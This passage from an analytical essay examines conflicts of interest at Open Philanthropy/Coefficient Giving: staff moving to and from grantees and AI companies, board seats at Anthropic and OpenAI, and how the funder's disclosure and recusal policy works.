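Robinson was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the company's board and advises its leaders, from 2023 until January 2026. According to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the end of his term, trustees have no financial stake in the company, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with it. The position gave him some power over an AI company, but Anthropic was not a grantee and he was no longer on Open Philanthropy's staff.

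Several people have moved in the other direction since 2023. Coefficient Giving's staff profiles include Julian Hazell, a former research assistant at the Centre for the Governance of AI who joined in August 2023, and Ryan Fugate, the Centre's former director of operations, who joined in June 2025. The Centre had received a $450,000 grant in 2020, according to a copy of the grant page in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)*. Ben Goldhaber, who joined in April 2026 to work on the governance of AI companies, had built up a research hub at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. Without the dates of any grants to FAR.AI, it is unclear whether his move counts as strict or loose.

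Junior moves like Hazell's rarely attract attention, but a former research assistant at a grantee can have a good deal of power over grantees within two years. Hazell joined as a program associate and has led grant investigations in fields from legal research to tests of AI capabilities. Muehlhauser named him as one of four early-career hires who all "moved tons of money" and helped shape the team's strategy in their first 18 months.

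Caleb Watney co-founded and co-led the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on science policy, immigration and AI. The funder had supported the Institute from its early days. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that he would oversee the funder's US AI policy work and its Abundance & Growth Fund. Muehlhauser, who had run the US policy portfolio, helped recruit him. Matt Clancy, who directs the fund, is a former colleague of Watney's from the Institute.

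Watney's move raises the worry about old loyalties more directly than Muehlhauser's did. Muehlhauser started as a researcher and did not become the named investigator for MIRI's grants. Watney took charge of the field his own think tank works in, and a former colleague runs one of the funds he oversees. Coefficient Giving praised the Institute's "incredible track record" but did not explain who would handle the Institute's future applications. Someone who has built a policy organization should be better at spotting others worth funding, and the conflict would be fairly easy to manage if somebody outside Watney's team decided on the Institute's grants.

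### A move to a company that is not a grantee

Joe Carlsmith worked full-time at Open Philanthropy from early 2019 and came to lead its research on questions such as how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In autumn 2025 he left for Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. His move is not a revolving-door case between the funder and a grantee, because Anthropic is a company with no Open Philanthropy grant that he could have favored or that could have been renewed after he left.

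The more relevant conflict is financial. Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic shares for the time being, and acknowledged that he would lose money if the company put safety ahead of commercial success. A researcher who hopes to join an AI company might also go easy on it. Carlsmith showed little sign of this when he wrote, as he left, that he thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of playing a role in human extinction. However, his published views can't show what he might have worked on if he had never considered the job.

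### Why these cases do not give a rate

| Person | Direction | Date of move | Role after the move | Grant status at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luke Muehlhauser | MIRI to Open Philanthropy | June 2015 | Research analyst; later head of AI governance grantmaking | Not yet a grantee; first grant in August 2016 |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy to CSET, after a period in Beijing | January 2019 | Director of strategy; later executive director | Grantee from its launch |
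| Julian Hazell | Centre for the Governance of AI to Open Philanthropy | August 2023 | Program associate | Grant in 2020; status in 2023 unclear |
| Ryan Fugate | Centre for the Governance of AI to Open Philanthropy | June 2025 | Senior program officer by 2026 | Grant in 2020; status in 2025 unclear |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy to Anthropic | Autumn 2025 | Work on Claude's character | Not a grantee |
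| Zach Robinson | Open Philanthropy to the Centre for Effective Altruism | Before January 2026 | Chief executive | Earlier grants; status at the move unclear |
| Ben Goldhaber | FAR.AI and the Future of Life Foundation to Coefficient Giving | April 2026 | Program officer | Unclear |
| Caleb Watney | Institute for Progress to Coefficient Giving | By July 2026 | Managing director of public policy | Earlier grantee; status in 2026 unclear |

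Five of the eight people moved to the funder, but this may be because such moves are easier to find. The funder publishes profiles of its current staff that list their previous jobs, including those at grantees. Someone who leaves for a grantee no longer appears among the current staff, and their new employer may not mention the old job. People also look harder at those who become prominent or controversial, as Toner did after she helped to remove Altman.

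The share of hires who came from grantees also has to be compared with the share of qualified candidates who worked at grantees. Suppose the funder hired 40 people for its AI work and 12 of them, or 30%, came from grantees. That is fewer than it would have hired by picking at random if half of all qualified candidates worked at grantees, but three times as many if only a tenth did. The share of candidates who work at grantees may be large in a field where one funder supports so many of the employers.

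A proper count would start with everyone who has worked on AI at the funder, including people who left, and record their previous and next employers with dates. Levine (2019) published part of such a record by describing the backgrounds of 13 new employees. The count would then match each move to the grants running at the time and to the person's authority over them. It would also need a rule for people who only partly leave. Ajeya Cotra, who used to lead the funder's technical AI safety program, was still a senior adviser there in March 2026, according to a copy of its team page on Longterm Wiki.

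Even an accurate rate of movement would not measure favoritism. A funder tends to both hire from and fund organizations it respects, so hires and grants would go together even if every decision were fair. A better test would compare how an organization's funding changed after one of its people joined the funder with the change at similar organizations that had no such tie. MIRI is a poor subject for this test because it had no Open Philanthropy grants before Muehlhauser moved. The test would also need to include applications that the funder rejected, and records of who recused themselves, who sat on the committee and when people began discussing their next jobs.

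## Board seats held by serving staff and the rules on conflicts of interest

Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while he ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, a field largely concerned with rules for companies like Anthropic. He was one of four directors in October 2023 and had a vote. Anthropic was not a grantee, so he is only loosely an example of staff helping to lead an organization that Open Philanthropy funds.

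How he got the seat is unclear. When he stepped down in May 2024, Anthropic thanked him for his help during its "first phase of growth", which suggests that he joined early, but it didn't say exactly when or who chose him. One online commenter, who cited no document, had a weak impression that Open Philanthropy could fill the seat until Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust took it over. If so, the seat resembled Karnofsky's at OpenAI, except that it was linked to an investment rather than a grant.

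Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). He was also a board observer at the company, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Politico. But he had conflicting loyalties, because as a director he had to act in Anthropic's interest, and as a grantmaker he supported people who might call for rules that would cost it money.

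### Politico's criticism

Politico reported mainly on a fellowship program. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

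Critics connected this to Anthropic, which Open Philanthropy's donors partly owned. Fellows paid with the donors' money were helping with AI bills, and one proposal under discussion was to require a license to build advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that a licensing system would entrench the few companies that could cope with it.

Mike Levine, the Open Philanthropy spokesperson, replied that the funder had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He also argued that the rules would burden only companies building the most powerful models, which would help smaller competitors. Many experts disagreed. Both sides have a point, since licensing would help start-ups that stay below the threshold for a license but hinder those that want to cross it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it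 "looks like picking winners", which is stronger evidence against the theory that the funder was doing Anthropic a favor.

Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the whole stake, which would now be worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit that their spokesman declined to name. The transfer stopped them from profiting personally when Anthropic went public in November 2026, but it may not have removed the funder's interest in Anthropic's success, because the shares could still pay for future grants. Two months before the listing, Stan reported that the next wave of AI safety funding depended on AI companies going public. Moskovitz has nevertheless called for Anthropic and its rivals to slow down, which a shareholder trying to raise the price would be unlikely to do.

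### Why Muehlhauser left

Anthropic explained that Muehlhauser wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #69* that Muehlhauser had given a more specific but compatible reason: the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy.

Mowshowitz didn't accept that there was a conflict. He argued that if Anthropic thought a director couldn't also support strong regulation, something might be very wrong there. He also suspected that Muehlhauser had kept the less important of his two jobs. Another commenter agreed, and added that Open Philanthropy could fairly easily have found someone with similar beliefs to replace him. The commenter had the impression that the funder supported little direct policy advocacy, and that most of what it did support was work Anthropic also favored, such as research on how to test AI models.

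That last point seems to me to count against keeping the seat.

Critics such as Raji feared that a funder with ties to Anthropic would back whatever Anthropic backed. With Muehlhauser on Anthropic's board, any overlap between the two organizations' positions would have looked like proof of this. Mowshowitz's argument is better, but even a director of a well-meaning company has to consider what a new rule would cost it. Muehlhauser would also have known confidential details of Anthropic's plans while recommending grants to groups that worked on rules for the company.

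He probably gave up less than his critics assumed. Commenters concluded from press reports and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that the trust would take control of his seat in July 2024. If he had stayed, he would have had about two more months on the board, unless the trust had chosen to keep him.

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had made a similar choice a few months earlier. He was chief executive of RAND, a large policy research organization, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023 to spend at his discretion. He joined Anthropic's trust that September and left in December to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. Politico had reported on both men's ties in October, but neither is known to have left because of the article.

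Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board during the 2017 grant is the clearest case of serving staff helping to govern an organization that Open Philanthropy was funding. Muehlhauser's and Matheny's seats were not at grantees.

### An Anthropic employee on the funder's board

Karnofsky's later position is the reverse of Muehlhauser's, since he works for an AI company and has helped govern the funder. He left Open Philanthropy's staff in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. He explained that he no longer did much grantmaking and that confusion about this was a problem, especially because he was married to the president of a major AI company. But he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being.

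In January 2025 he joined Anthropic's technical staff to work on safety strategy. Anthropic did not announce the hire, which Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the following month. He was apparently still one of Coefficient Giving's five directors in autumn 2026, along with Tuna, Moskovitz, the chief executive Alexander Berger and Divesh Makan.

His reasons for leaving the staff apply at least as strongly to the board seat now that he works for Anthropic himself. Managers and senior leaders decide on most grants, so he could easily stay out of any one decision. He would find it much harder to stay out of discussions about how much to spend on AI safety, or how far to support groups such as Redwood Research, which has investigated his employer's competitor OpenAI.

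Few people know the funder or the field as well as Karnofsky does. Moskovitz has said that his and Tuna's giving would have looked very different without Karnofsky, particularly on AI and farm animal welfare. They would presumably still ask for his advice if he left the board, and outsiders would then know even less about his role.

Karnofsky has been open about his wife's shares. When he moved to Carnegie, he said that she did not plan to sell all of them, partly because they carried important voting rights, and that selling them would not make him impartial anyway. He also said that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that his proposals would probably lower the value of the shares if they had any effect. Readers can take these statements into account when they judge his published work, but grant applicants can't do the same with what he says in board meetings.

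### Christiano and the OpenAI Foundation

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment may look like Open Philanthropy regaining its seat, because he was once its technical adviser and his ties to Karnofsky were among those disclosed in 2017.

The dates don't support that, because the OpenAI grant had ended more than six years earlier. Christiano had since left OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), served on Anthropic's trust and become head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. His more immediate conflict was with his government work, since he was still a senior technical adviser at NIST, the agency that houses the institute. OpenAI said in its announcement that he would recuse himself at NIST from matters involving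 OpenAI and from evaluating models.

An organization can also handle a conflict by avoiding the funder's money. In 2022 Open Philanthropy funded ARC, which Christiano returned to lead in August 2026. According to one of the funder's critics, ARC later avoided its money because Christiano's wife, Ajeya Cotra, worked at Open Philanthropy. The critic thought this hurt other organizations, because ARC and METR, a group that split off from it to test AI models, took a large share of the money available from other donors and left the rest more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser said only that the funder had supported ARC before and would do so again if ARC needed the money.

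### How the conflict policy works

A 2025 summary of Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy defines a conflict of interest as an actual or perceived conflict between a person's private interests and their official responsibilities. Grant investigators face additional review. Each keeps a list, updated at least once a year, of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grantmaking. The relationships include those with relatives, partners, close friends, mentors and former employers.

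The funder's lawyers consult its leaders, and sometimes the investigator, as they review the list. They draw up a shorter list of "material conflicts" that require action. The investigator may only have to tell the other people who approve the grant. In more serious cases, an independent reviewer evaluates the grant or the investigator withdraws from it. The choice depends on how intense the conflict is, how great the risk of real or apparent bias is, and whether another suitable reviewer is available. At the start of every investigation or renewal, the investigator must make sure that their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict.

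Suppose Ana, from the earlier example, had instead left the Larch Institute in 2023 to become a grant investigator, and Larch applies for a renewal a year later. Ana has to list Larch as a former employer, and the lawyers decide what to do about it. They might well have her withdraw if Larch's director is a close friend, but telling the approvers about the job might be enough if she had worked there briefly ten years ago.

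But suppose Ana is the only person on the staff who understands Larch's research. The lack of another reviewer is then a reason to let her continue, even though her tie is just as strong. This is probably most common in small, specialized fields, where investigators are also most likely to know the applicants. Telling the approvers about the tie may also be a weak check, now that there is often only one approver besides the investigator.

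The summary does not list possible future employers among the relationships to disclose, though an investigator discussing a job with a grantee would presumably have to report it under a catch-all for other interests. It also has no specific rule about seats on grantees' boards, but Coefficient Giving's later policy covers them.

The policy was written for staff, but some of the most important ties are between donors and grantees. In 2016 Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company Moskovitz ran. Open Philanthropy recommended its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. The investment doesn't show that the grant was a favor, but the relationship disclosure on the grant page covered Karnofsky and two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, not Moskovitz.

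### What the funder stopped publishing

Open Philanthropy used to include relationship disclosures in its public accounts of grants. In August 2017 it stopped doing so by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. It said its views on what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures had unnecessarily invaded the privacy of its staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed publicly or that were important to the case for a grant.

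The privacy concern is reasonable. Disclosing a romance or friendship exposes two people, one of whom may not have agreed to it, and readers in a small field can often guess who they are. But the investigators' lists also include former employers, and most people publish their own work histories. The funder could have continued to disclose professional ties while keeping personal ones private.

As a result, when a grant page has no disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether anyone had a tie. Muehlhauser's name, for example, is missing from the account of MIRI's 2016 grant, but Open Philanthropy may have disclosed his tie at the time and deleted the disclosure a year later. Outsiders also can't find out which remedy the lawyers chose or whether anyone withdrew.

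### The argument for bias

The argument that these ties bias Open Philanthropy's grants has three premises: the ties are common, they influence its decisions, and its conflict-of-interest rules do not remove that influence.

Open Philanthropy acknowledges in its own policy that many of its staff are involved in, or close to, organizations and communities that benefit from its grants. Links to Anthropic alone include Muehlhauser's board seat, Karnofsky's job and the move that Carlsmith describes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. The best defense of such ties is that there are few experts to choose from, and anyone qualified to judge alignment research has probably worked with some of the people applying for money to do it. That is a good reason to tolerate the ties, but a funder that pays to train much of a field and then hires from it has some control over how small the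 pool of experts stays.

There is much less evidence that the ties sway decisions. Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant it considered for MIRI in 2016 despite its staff's connections there. A tie can also work against an applicant, if an investigator has a grudge or is anxious to look fair. Levine told Politico that many of the funder's AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophic risks. Muehlhauser later posted examples of staff and grantees criticizing leading AI companies, because some people doubted that this was common. A colleague had collected the examples for convenience, and Muehlhauser withdrew two after a reader questioned whether the journalists involved were grantees. The examples show that people can criticize AI companies and still get funding, but not how many applicants kept quiet or were turned down.

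Muehlhauser has also said that the funder's AI staff often disagree about which grants are good enough, and that they have never decided by majority vote. This makes a shared bias toward particular organizations less likely. However, if colleagues would reach different conclusions about the same application, the outcome may depend heavily on who handles it, and a personal tie could then affect the decision.

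The rules leave some effect of a conflict of interest in place, because an investigator who discloses a tie and carries on still gathers the evidence and writes the case for the grant. Open Philanthropy can reply that approvers who know about the tie can allow for it, and that replacing the investigator with someone who doesn't understand the work would cause different mistakes. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the lawyers choose each remedy. Open Philanthropy could publish those numbers every year without naming anyone.
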